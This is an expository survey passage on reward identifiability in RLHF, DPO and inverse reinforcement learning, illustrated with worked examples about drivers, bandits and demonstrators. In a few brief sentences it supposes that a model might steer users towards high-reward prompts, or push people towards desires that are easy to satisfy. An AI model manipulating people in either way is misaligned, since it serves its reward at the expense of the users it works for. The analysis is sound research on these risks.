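Adding an amount b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x multiplies each exponential by exp(b(x)), which cancels in the win probability. For example, the better response has a 73% chance of winning whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine b(x), which leaves one unknown number per prompt.

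These offsets don't affect which response is best for a given prompt. They are like the driver's enjoyment of sunny weather, because the model cannot choose which prompt it receives. They matter if someone compares rewards across prompts, for example to find the questions that a model answers worst. They could also matter in a long conversation, where a response affects what the user asks next. A model trained on these rewards might then steer the user towards prompts that happen to have high offsets.

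*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) handles this ambiguity with a pessimistic method. The method keeps every reward that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference policy. It must subtract the reference policy's reward because the comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the reference policy generated one side of the comparisons, the chosen policy will, with high probability, do at least as well as the reference.

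Their concentrability coefficient for comparisons is the largest value, over all candidate rewards r, of

(average error in the reward difference between target and reference) / (root-mean-square error in the reward difference between compared trajectories).

The errors of r are measured against the true reward, and the coefficient is zero if this ratio is never positive. The coefficient is large if some candidate reward is almost right about the pairs people compared but badly wrong about how the target compares with the reference.

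This definition accounts for generalisation. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the number of correct facts in a response. If the compared responses typically differ by two facts, and the target policy's responses contain six more facts on average than the reference's, the coefficient is 3. It stays at 3 even if no response as good as the target's appears in the data. Without an assumption about the form of the reward, the data would have to include the target's responses.

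Zhan and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the target policy is at most proportional to the coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound also grows with a factor κ, which measures how little the choice probabilities respond to a change in reward when the two options already differ greatly in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if all rewards lie within a range of 1, and about 150 if they lie within a range of 5. The wider range could require almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, because when people nearly always choose the same option, their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

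### Covering each step is not enough for comparisons

When people compare complete trajectories, the data may need to cover whole trajectories, not only individual steps. Suppose a driver's trip has two legs, with a choice between a fast and a scenic road on each. Half the logged trips take the scenic road and then the fast one, and the other half take the fast road and then the scenic one. Every road appears on half the trips, so the ordinary per-step coefficient is only 2 for the policy that always takes the scenic road.

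Suppose that she consistently rates the two kinds of trip as equally good. Then the scenic road's reward minus the fast road's must be the same on each leg. The best trip is scenic on both legs if this difference is positive and fast on both if it is negative. Comparisons between the logged trips cannot distinguish these cases, however many she makes, but a record of her reward on each leg would.

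Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem. Even if the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, there are cases with a per-step coefficient just above 1 in which no method's expected loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A guarantee for every such case therefore needs a stricter condition, such as a limit on the *per-trajectory* coefficient, which is the largest ratio of a complete trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. In the example, this coefficient is infinite because no logged trip is scenic on both legs.

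The per-trajectory coefficient can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the data come from a policy that picks between two actions at random on each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰, or about a million. For a language model, each token is a step. A policy that makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than it was in the data makes the whole response about 17,000 times as likely.

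Zhan and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the per-trajectory coefficient is unavoidable when the form of the reward is unrestricted. The dynamics are easier to learn from the same data, because a trajectory records each transition separately even when a person judges only the whole trajectory. Their bound for unknown dynamics therefore adds a term that depends only on per-step coverage.

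One way to avoid the exponential growth is to ask people about smaller pieces. In the example, comparing the two roads on the first leg alone would show whether she prefers the scenic one. Zhan and colleagues analyse a version in which people compare two actions in the same state, assuming the best policy is followed afterwards. The data then need to cover the best policy's states and actions at each step, along with all the alternative actions in those states. Their guarantee also assumes that states where another action is nearly as good as the best one are not too common. These comparisons show how much better one action is than another under the current dynamics but, like log π, they don't separate the immediate reward from later ones.

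### Offline and online training from the same comparisons

Two ways of training a language model on the same comparisons can need different coverage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. They also penalise it for moving far from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the *new* policy generates. Song and colleagues call this method online because it samples new responses, even though it collects no new human judgements.

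Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling. It treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π until this formula fits the recorded comparisons. Early work described the two methods as equivalent because they share a theoretical objective.

An example with three responses shows how they can differ. For some prompt, the reference policy produces a good summary half the time, a poor one half the time, and gibberish never. People prefer the good summary to the poor one 73% of the time, and β = 1. Both of the following policies then fit the comparisons equally well:

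| Response | Reference policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 50% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Poor summary | 50% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The comparisons include only the two summaries, so DPO's objective depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, which is 2.7 in both cases. The shared offset cancels, just as b(x) did. Even perfectly accurate comparisons would not help. Under RLHF, however, Policy 2 has an infinite penalty because it generates a response that the reference policy never generates.

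Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the best policy. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to stay below a fixed bound for every policy and response. RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why online methods often perform better in practice.

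The weaker condition may still not give a useful guarantee. A policy can produce a response 10% of the time that the reference policy produces about twice in a million, and still have a KL divergence of only 1 from the reference policy. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 57,000, so the reward model could be badly wrong about that response without fitting the data noticeably worse. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the limit on this ratio is reasonably small, and point out that the KL penalty alone does not ensure this.

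Their requirement for DPO also concerns the worst case. A real language model does not set the probability of each response independently, so learning from two responses changes the probability it gives a third. Song and colleagues use this to explain why training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. If both are poor and the model generalises correctly, the lost probability goes to a better response outside the data, but if the model does not generalise correctly, it can go to a worse one.

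They also propose HyPO, a remedy that needs less computation than full RLHF. It trains on the recorded comparisons as DPO does, but also samples responses from the current policy to estimate and limit the KL divergence. In the three-response example, sampling would quickly reveal Policy 2's large KL divergence, and nobody would have to judge the gibberish. HyPO outperformed DPO on a summarisation task and on general chat benchmarks, and on the summarisation task it also stayed closer to the reference policy.

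## What can be learned from an agent that is still exploring?

An agent that is still learning supplies demonstrations and exploration data at the same time. It tries actions before it knows whether they are good, and it usually gives up the terrible ones sooner than the mediocre ones. An optimal expert has stopped trying worse actions, so its choices no longer show how much worse they are.

Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer a reward by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) answer this for multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed mean that the agent does not know. In the *inverse bandit problem*, the observer sees which arm the agent picks in each round but none of the rewards,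 and has to estimate how far each arm's mean is below the best arm's.

### Reading the gap from the pulls

Suppose a delivery firm sends 10,000 parcels, one at a time, by either of two routes. The payoff is 1 if a parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. A competitor sees which route each parcel takes but not when it arrives.

The firm's software uses an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. For each route, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the average payoff so far:

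average payoff + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the planned number of parcels and n is the number already sent by that route. The next parcel takes the route with the higher total. Its bonus then shrinks, so its total tends to fall back towards the other route's. Over time, the rule keeps the two totals nearly equal, which means that the better route's lead in average payoff must roughly equal the worse route's lead in bonus. The bonuses depend only on the counts, which the competitor can see:

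gap ≈ √(2 ln T) × (1/√n_worse − 1/√n_better).

If 400 of the 10,000 parcels took the worse route, the estimated gap is about 4.29 × (1/√400 − 1/√9,600) = 0.17. The estimate would be 0.39 if only 100 parcels took that route, and 0.05 if 2,000 did.

Guo and colleagues use the same difference in bonuses but calculate it at the last switch from the worse arm to the best one, not at the end. Just before the switch, the worse arm had the higher total, and just after it, the best arm did, so the difference between the averages lies between two nearly equal numbers. After the last switch, only the best arm's count grows, and the totals can move apart. If the firm last used the worse route for parcel 9,000, the counts at that point were 400 and 8,600, and the estimate is 0.168 instead of 0.171. The final counts are a good approximation here because the last switch came late.

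### The price of the information

The estimate cannot be more accurate than the firm's own experience allows. If two possible on-time rates for the worse route are too close for 400 parcels to tell apart, the software will behave almost identically under both, and so the competitor cannot tell them apart either. Guo and colleagues prove that for any learning rule and any method of estimation, there are problems in which the expected error is at least

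1/(16√n),

where n is the expected number of pulls of the arm in question, provided that this number is at least 1. The result covers arms that pay 0 or 1 with means between 1/4 and 3/4.

With two arms, the agent's regret is the gap multiplied by the number of pulls of the worse arm. The firm's regret is 0.17 × 400 = 68 parcels that would have arrived on time by the better route. For a given gap, the observer's smallest achievable error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√regret, so halving it requires four times as much regret.

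Guo and colleagues' estimator comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. An observer who saw every payoff and averaged them would also have an error proportional to 1/√n, so not seeing the payoffs reduces accuracy little. But an efficient learner reveals this information slowly. If the firm planned for a million parcels instead of 10,000, the rule would send about 890 by the worse route, and the competitor's error would fall by only a third.

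The second type of learner, successive arm elimination, pulls all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average falls more than twice the bonus below the best. The gap is therefore approximately twice the bonus at the arm's last pull. A firm that dropped the worse route after 2,500 parcels on each would reveal a gap of 2 × 4.29/√2,500 = 0.17. It would also have sent about six times as many parcels by that route as the UCB firm did.

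In simulations with two arms, Guo and colleagues varied how much the UCB learner explored. The squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to regret, and learners with different amounts of exploration followed the same line. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the learner soon stopped pulling them.

They also applied the method to searches for the best way to charge a battery, using simulated lifetimes based partly on real experiments. They could estimate the lifetimes of 20 charging protocols from the order in which a UCB algorithm tested them, and the errors shrank as the search went on. A record of such a search could help a laboratory compare protocols without repeating the experiments, but only if the laboratory knew how the search algorithm had worked.

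### Learners whose actions have later consequences

In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq, Geist and colleagues extend the idea to MDPs. They assume that the learner improves by *soft policy improvement*. It calculates the Q-values of its current policy π₁, including future entropy bonuses, and then adopts a policy π₂ that picks actions in proportion to exp(Q/λ). Hence λ log π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) plus a number that depends only on the state, and the following reward explains the step:

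r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + γλ E[KL(π₁‖π₂) at s′].

The KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed in the next state. Once the learner's policy stops changing, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to λ log π, the usual reward for an entropy-regularised expert. Two consecutive policies therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping.

They do not remove the shaping. Suppose a learner in the two rooms starts by pressing both buttons equally often, with λ = 1. After one soft improvement, it heads for B 71% of the time. The KL divergence is the same in both rooms, so the formula returns log π₂ plus a constant, which is the reward that left an agent stuck in A after the rewiring. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged, so a longer record of learning in the same rooms would not remove the shaping either.

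An observer can infer a useful reward before the learner performs well. In a grid world where the highest possible score was 5.68, the learner's second policy scored only 0.72, but an agent trained on the reward inferred from the learner's first two policies scored 5.68.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the learner changes its policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each update is a linear function of the unknown weights w:

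change in parameters = learning rate × G w.

Each column of G describes how the parameters affect the expected total of one feature. Least squares then recovers the weights w, provided every change in w would alter some update. This condition would fail if some combination of the features were a shaping term, because shaping shifts every policy's return equally.

A learner choosing between two arms shows what an observer can infer from its updates. The learner has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the better arm, and p is the probability of that choice. Each update raises the log-odds by the learning rate × p(1 − p) × the gap between the arms' expected rewards. With a learning rate of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the log-odds rise by 0.05 at p = 0.5 but by only 0.002 at p = 0.99, so the signal weakens as the learner comes closer to always choosing the better arm. An observer who wrongly believed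 that the learning rate was 2 would infer a gap of 0.1. Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, can estimate unknown learning rates together with the reward weights, but the updates determine only the product of the rates and weights, so the reward's scale remains unknown.

In practice, an observer must also estimate each policy from a limited number of trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues' error bound includes a term that more learning steps cannot remove, because every step depends on an imperfect estimate of G. Only more trajectories per policy reduce this term, although it made no visible difference in their grid-world test.

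### Several imperfect demonstrators

Agents that have stopped learning can also reveal how much worse other actions are, if the observer knows how far from optimal the agents are. Our commuting driver always takes the main road. Suppose a colleague with the same reward always takes the lane, and the observer knows that he loses at most 3 in reward by doing so. The main road's advantage over the lane must then be between 0 and 3, and its true value is 2.4.

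*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) derives the general version. In the formula for the feasible reward set, each imperfect expert puts an upper limit on the penalties for actions that it takes and the optimal expert avoids. An imperfect expert is most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well. These limits do not restrict the shaping function v, and the method still needs an optimal expert.

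*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops that requirement. For each demonstrator, the observer declares a maximum loss ε and keeps the rewards under which the demonstrator loses no more than that, measured per step. The feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for everyone. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and it certainly shrinks the set if

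ε < (share of time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited) / (number of pairs already visited).

Suppose earlier demonstrators visited 100 state-action pairs. A reward of 0.01 on each of these pairs and zero elsewhere makes all the demonstrators optimal. A newcomer that spends 30% of its time on other pairs would lose 0.003 under this reward, so setting the newcomer's maximum loss below 0.003 rules the reward out. The threshold is small because the method requires all rewards to sum to one.

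The paper gives two conditions for recovering rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. One is that some weighted average of the demonstrators' visitation frequencies comes close to the optimal policy's, with small declared losses. The other does not need any demonstrator, or any mixture of them, to be nearly optimal. Consider a false reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than 0.02, and a demonstrator with a declared maximum loss of 0.10. The false reward is ruled out if there is a correct reward for which both of these hold:

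- The demonstrator loses at least 0.08 under the correct reward, so its declared maximum is nearly exact.
- The false reward puts the demonstrator even further behind the optimal policy than the correct reward does.

Under the false reward, the demonstrator would score more than 0.08 below the truly optimal policy, which would itself score more than 0.02 below the best policy for that reward. The demonstrator's total loss would then exceed the declared 0.10. If demonstrators can expose every such false reward in this way, the only rewards that remain are those under which the truly optimal policy loses at most 0.02.

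In experiments on a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use a different portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the reward inferred by the new method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to what the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

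The language-model experiment used arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. A model trained on their responses had to give a correct answer a higher score than an answer with at most one wrong call. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward. The experiment only tested whether the model can recognise good answers, so it does not show whether training on the model's scores would produce them.

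Even perfect recovery in the paper's sense leaves the constant reward in the set. To choose a useful reward, the method selects the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse. The declared losses are a more serious difficulty, because they are in units of the reward that the observer is trying to infer. A figure that is too low can rule out the true reward, so the paper suggests starting with high figures, which rule out little, and lowering them while checking performance. This requires some independent way to judge performance.

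### When the observer does not know how the agent explores

Regret alone does not guarantee that the observer can learn the gaps. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that picks arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the one with the best average. With 10,000 parcels, a firm using this rule would experiment on about 460 of them, whether the gap was 0.05 or 0.5. The firm would lose reward by exploring, but the competitor would learn only which route it chose. The competitor can infer the gaps only if the amount of exploration depends on them.

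Not knowing the rule's settings is less harmful if the competitor knows the type of rule. If the firm's software uses bonuses twice as large as the competitor assumes, the true gap is 0.34 instead of 0.17. With several routes, all the estimates would be wrong by the same factor, so the competitor could still tell that one route falls twice as far short as another.

Stuart Russell returned to the question as a co-author of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues. They ask what an observer can infer knowing only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss per round tends to zero. They find that the observer can infer the best action and nothing more. For example, a learner that always pulls the first arm has no regret if that arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but also if all arms give the same reward. A rule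 with low regret in every bandit would have to explore, but even then the observer may be unable to infer the gaps between the arms' rewards, as with the explore-then-commit rule. Guo and colleagues can recover these gaps because they know the learner's rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can infer rewards from a learner that picks actions in proportion to exp(β × estimated reward), if its estimates converge to the truth. The observer takes logarithms of the action frequencies, as with an entropy-regularised expert. Suppose β = 1 and the true reward margin between two actions is 1. If the learner is indifferent for its first 100 choices and knows the margin exactly after that, the expected frequencies imply a margin of 0.89 over 1,000 choices and 0.99 over 10,000. The error from early exploration shrinks as choices accumulate. The information comes from the randomness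 that remains after the learner's estimates converge, so the observer must know β to recover the scale of the rewards.

Methods for sequential tasks sometimes tolerate a wrong rule. Jacq and colleagues tested theirs in the grid world on learners that used other algorithms, and also assumed λ = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3:

| Learner's algorithm | Learner's best score | Score of agent trained on inferred reward |
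|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between a uniform and an optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The scores come from the environment where the learning took place, so they cannot reveal errors due to shaping. The environment also stayed the same in four simulated robot tasks, and the trained agent beat the learner in three of them. In the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the trained agent did worse than the learner's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the method inferred that falling was rewarded because the learner fell often early in training.

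In Ramponi and colleagues' grid world, the earlier method failed on a learner that followed the gradient, while LOGEL recovered the reward weights from all four types of learner they tried. LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopping robot, but it only had to fit weights for two features, distance moved and action size, whereas the earlier method had to fit a neural network. The choice of features may explain part of the improvement.

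*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only trajectories, but assumes that the learner uses a particular gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, with a small and known learning rate. An observer can meet this requirement when the learner is software whose settings are available. Guo and colleagues defend their own assumption similarly, pointing out that experimenters often use standard bandit algorithms. But people often randomise their choices, and Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem.

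## What if the expert does not choose as the method assumes?

If a driver takes the main road on 73% of mornings, we can infer that she prefers it by 2.4 only if she follows the exponential rule with λ = 2.4. If she let a weighted coin decide, we could infer nothing about her preferences from the same record. Every identifiability result so far is conditional in the same way. The inferred margin depends on both her choices and an assumption about how she turns rewards into choices, and her choices can't fully test that assumption.

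### One habit, several explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an observer who assumes nothing about how the person chooses. It describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy exactly and has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

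For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as one that returns that policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. A driver who takes the main road every morning fits all of these explanations:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the best route | Reward A from the first section |
| Reversed | Picks the worst route | Reward A with every sign flipped |
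| Habit | Takes the main road whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for the main road, 0 for the lane |

A navigation system based on the reversed explanation would send her down the lane, while one based on the greedy explanation would keep her on the main road even after roadworks made a jam certain.

Watching her in more environments does not help. If the chance of a jam rises to 60%, a rational driver switches to the lane, and so does a driver who picks the worst route under the flipped reward. A driver following a habit can also take the main road in one environment and the lane in another. A second environment can often rule out potential shaping, however.

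Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a bound by Everitt and colleagues (2017). If every reward remains possible, any policy the observer adopts has, under some reward, at least half the largest regret any policy could have. In the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest regret is 20, so the observer's regret could be at least 10 whichever policy it adopts. An observer who knew the expert was entropy-regularised could find the best policy in those rooms from the same behaviour.

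### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the reasonable explanation here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

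1. Anyone who has a program for a compatible planner and reward can obtain the policy by applying one to the other. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into the habit explanation by adding a few instructions: ignore the reward, return this policy, and set the reward to zero. The greedy explanation takes only a few more.
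3. The habit and greedy explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation of all.
4. Any explanation can be reversed by flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner flip it back, which adds very little. The reversed explanation is therefore about as simple as the one it reverses.

This shows that no explanation can be much simpler than a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation, the one that agrees with human judgements about what a person wants and where she makes mistakes, is considerably more complex. It would have to specify every bias in detail. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than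 for wine.

Judging rationality seems to take some information that is not in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence doesn't show how much extra information is needed. The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, since the reasonable explanation would then roughly tie with the habit explanation and would still have a reversed twin.

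The argument depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable explanation and every other explanation needs a very long program. Choosing the simplest explanation would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions in their argument add only a small number of bits. They leave "small" to intuition and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

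Even a few bits can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit. An explanation that is ten bits shorter than another is therefore about a thousand times as likely under the prior. If a language has a command for picking the best option but none for picking the worst, the reversed explanation needs extra bits, so the prior gives more weight to the rational one. If the language has both commands, the prior need not favour either. A preference for the rational explanation would then come from the designer's choice of language, not from the driver's behaviour.

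Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the habit explanation, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy explanation, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the habit explanation, whose reward is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude both, but a mixture that uses the habit explanation in some states and the greedy one in the others could still pass.

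### Where the missing assumption can come from

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*.

The weak assumption that the driver does not systematically work against her own interests excludes the reversed explanation. It doesn't exclude the other two, because the main road is the best choice under the greedy reward and no worse than the lane under a zero reward. Also assuming that she cares about travel time, and not about particular roads, would exclude them. Her record of trips supports neither assumption.

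Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. If an advert leads people to buy a product, they may like it, or the advert may have overridden their preferences, and both explanations predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that assigns some probability to each explanation might gain expected reward by pushing people towards desires that are easy to satisfy, even if it calculates that those desires are probably not genuine.

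Another reply is to allow only certain planners. Evans and colleagues, for example, infer preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. The methods for learners with known exploration rules make a similar restriction. The observer can tell that the class of planners is wrong if none of them fits the data, but not if the true planner is outside the class and another one happens to fit.

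An observer could instead learn the planner from tasks where the person's reward is known, then apply it to other tasks. This assumes the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because she has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. In the first case, she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls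 if it is above 50%. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

Reading a procedure like this requires knowing what its internal variables represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled program. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also uncertain evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

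### How much error each model tolerates

Most methods avoid these extreme ambiguities by assuming one of the standard models. Skalse and Abate study what happens if that model is slightly wrong. In their setting, the expert follows one choice rule, but the observer assumes another and accepts any reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. They call the error harmless if every such reward ranks policies as the true reward does. Under a weaker standard, these rewards need only have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

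| Error | What the observer can still rely on in the original environment |
|---|---|
| Wrong λ for a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert | The ranking of policies |
| Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the expert only takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The best policies, but not the full ranking |
| Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the expert is entropy-regularised | Not even the best policy in general |
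| Assuming optimality when the expert follows any other rule | Not even the best policy in general |
| Wrong discount factor or dynamics, by any amount | Not even the best policy in general |

A wrong λ changes only the scale of the inferred reward. An observer who sees the driver take the main road on 73% of mornings and assumes λ = 10 infers a margin of 10 instead of 2.4, but still ranks the driver's options correctly. The error becomes harmful if someone weighs the inferred reward against a road toll, or combines experts with different values of λ.

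Boltzmann rationality can be quite wrong as a model of the expert and still lead an observer to the best policy. A driver who takes the better of two routes on 90% of mornings, however small the difference between them, is not Boltzmann-rational. An observer who assumes she is will misjudge how strongly she prefers the better route but will still identify it.

Confusing the two standard models of noisy choice can be worse. Suppose one street leads to a car park with a reward of 1, while another leads to a junction with two car parks, each with a reward of 0.5. Nothing else has any reward, and the driver has no choices after parking. With λ = 1, an entropy-regularised driver values the junction at 0.5 + log 2 = 1.19, where log 2 is the bonus for randomness. With γ = 0.9, she takes the street to the junction 54% of the time. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will infer that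 this street is better, although its true return is lower by 0.45.

The optimality model has no such tolerance because it assumes the expert's actions are exactly the optimal ones. If the expert follows a different rule, that assumption will be false for some rewards.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate's strongest negative results concern errors in the discount factor and the dynamics. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. No method based on a standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the rewards are almost unrelated, if its discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds whenever the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state. The same limit applies to any error in the dynamics.

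The two rooms show how this can happen. The expert has γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and B is worth 1 per step, so it heads for B 71% of the time. The observer assumes γ = 0.89. For any function v, the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that fits the policy under that assumption. With v(A) = 200 and v(B) = 0, the rewards are:

- **Stay in A:** −1.24 + 200 − 0.89 × 200 = 20.76
- **Switch in A:** −0.34 + 200 = 199.66
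- **Stay in B:** −0.34
- **Switch in B:** −1.24 − 0.89 × 200 = −179.24

This reward produces exactly the observed policy at γ = 0.89. Suppose an agent uses it in the same rooms with the correct γ of 0.9. Staying in A returns 207.6, while switching to B and staying there returns 196.6, so the agent stays in A. If it starts in B, it moves to A despite the penalty of 179.24, because it expects a return of 7.6 overall instead of −3.4. Its true return is 0 from A and 1 from B, while the best possible returns are 9 and 10.

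The shaping cancels at 0.89 but not at 0.9, where it leaves a bonus of 0.01 × v for each arrival in a room. This makes each arrival in A worth an extra 2, more than the 0.9 by which log π favours heading for B.

This example depends on very large rewards, although rewards of 0 and 1 explain the behaviour equally well. An observer who required all rewards to lie between −1 and 1 would have rejected the large rewards. But if the error in γ were 0.1 instead of 0.01, a difference of just over 9 in v would be enough to reverse the agent's choice.

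The harm also depends on which discount factor the agent plans with. If the agent planned with 0.89, the value the observer assumed, the shaping would cancel and the agent would go to B. Skalse and Abate compare the true and inferred rewards under the same discount factor, so their result does not show that inferring and planning with the same slightly wrong value must fail. The danger is greater when someone infers a reward using a guessed discount factor or an approximate simulator and then trains an agent under the correct conditions.

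A one-percentage-point error in the dynamics can also change a decision if rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose an optimal driver always takes the main road, and jams occur on 19% of mornings, but the observer believes the figure is 20%. As before, a reward of −65 for the main road on a clear morning and +210 in a jam fits her behaviour under that belief, with her other rewards unchanged. At the true rate of 19%, the average reward for the main road is −12.75 instead of −10. The main road's Q-value is then −16.2, just below the lane's −16, so a navigation system using this reward with the correct dynamics would wrongly recommend the lane.

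Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which any finite sample will contain. If B is worth 0.01 more than A, the expert heads for B 50.2% of the time, and if B is worth 0.01 less, 49.8%. A tiny error in the policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference. They prove that every choice rule that varies smoothly with the reward has this weakness, but their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider it natural to exclude. If B is worth 1 more, the expert heads for B 71% of the time. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room, underestimating that figure by one percentage point lowers the inferred difference only to about 0.95.

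### Patience, beliefs and preferences

Economists study a related problem in which the observer knows the choice rule but not the person's discount factor or beliefs. Suppose insulating a house costs 100 in units of reward and saves some energy every year from next year onwards. Half of the households in some group choose to insulate, so under the exponential rule the two options have equal Q-values. At least three explanations fit:

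| Explanation | Discount factor | Value of a year's saving | Believed chance of a saving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.9 | 11.1 | 100% |
| Cares little about the saving | 0.95 | 5.3 | 100% |
| Doubts that insulation works | 0.95 | 11.1 | 47% |

In each case, the discounted value of future savings is 100. If the price falls by half, all three explanations predict the same response. But if a convincing trial shows that the saving is certain, the value of insulation rises to 211 for the doubtful households and stays at 100 for the others. A government choosing between a subsidy and an information campaign needs to know which explanation is correct.

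Rawat and Rust describe the general problem as recovering the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs together from a policy, which is impossible without further restrictions. In the two rooms, nine numbers are unknown: four rewards, four transition probabilities and the discount factor. The policy provides only two known numbers, one choice probability per room.

The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. If households doubted whether insulation works, an observer who made this assumption and knew their discount factor would conclude that they cared little about the saving.

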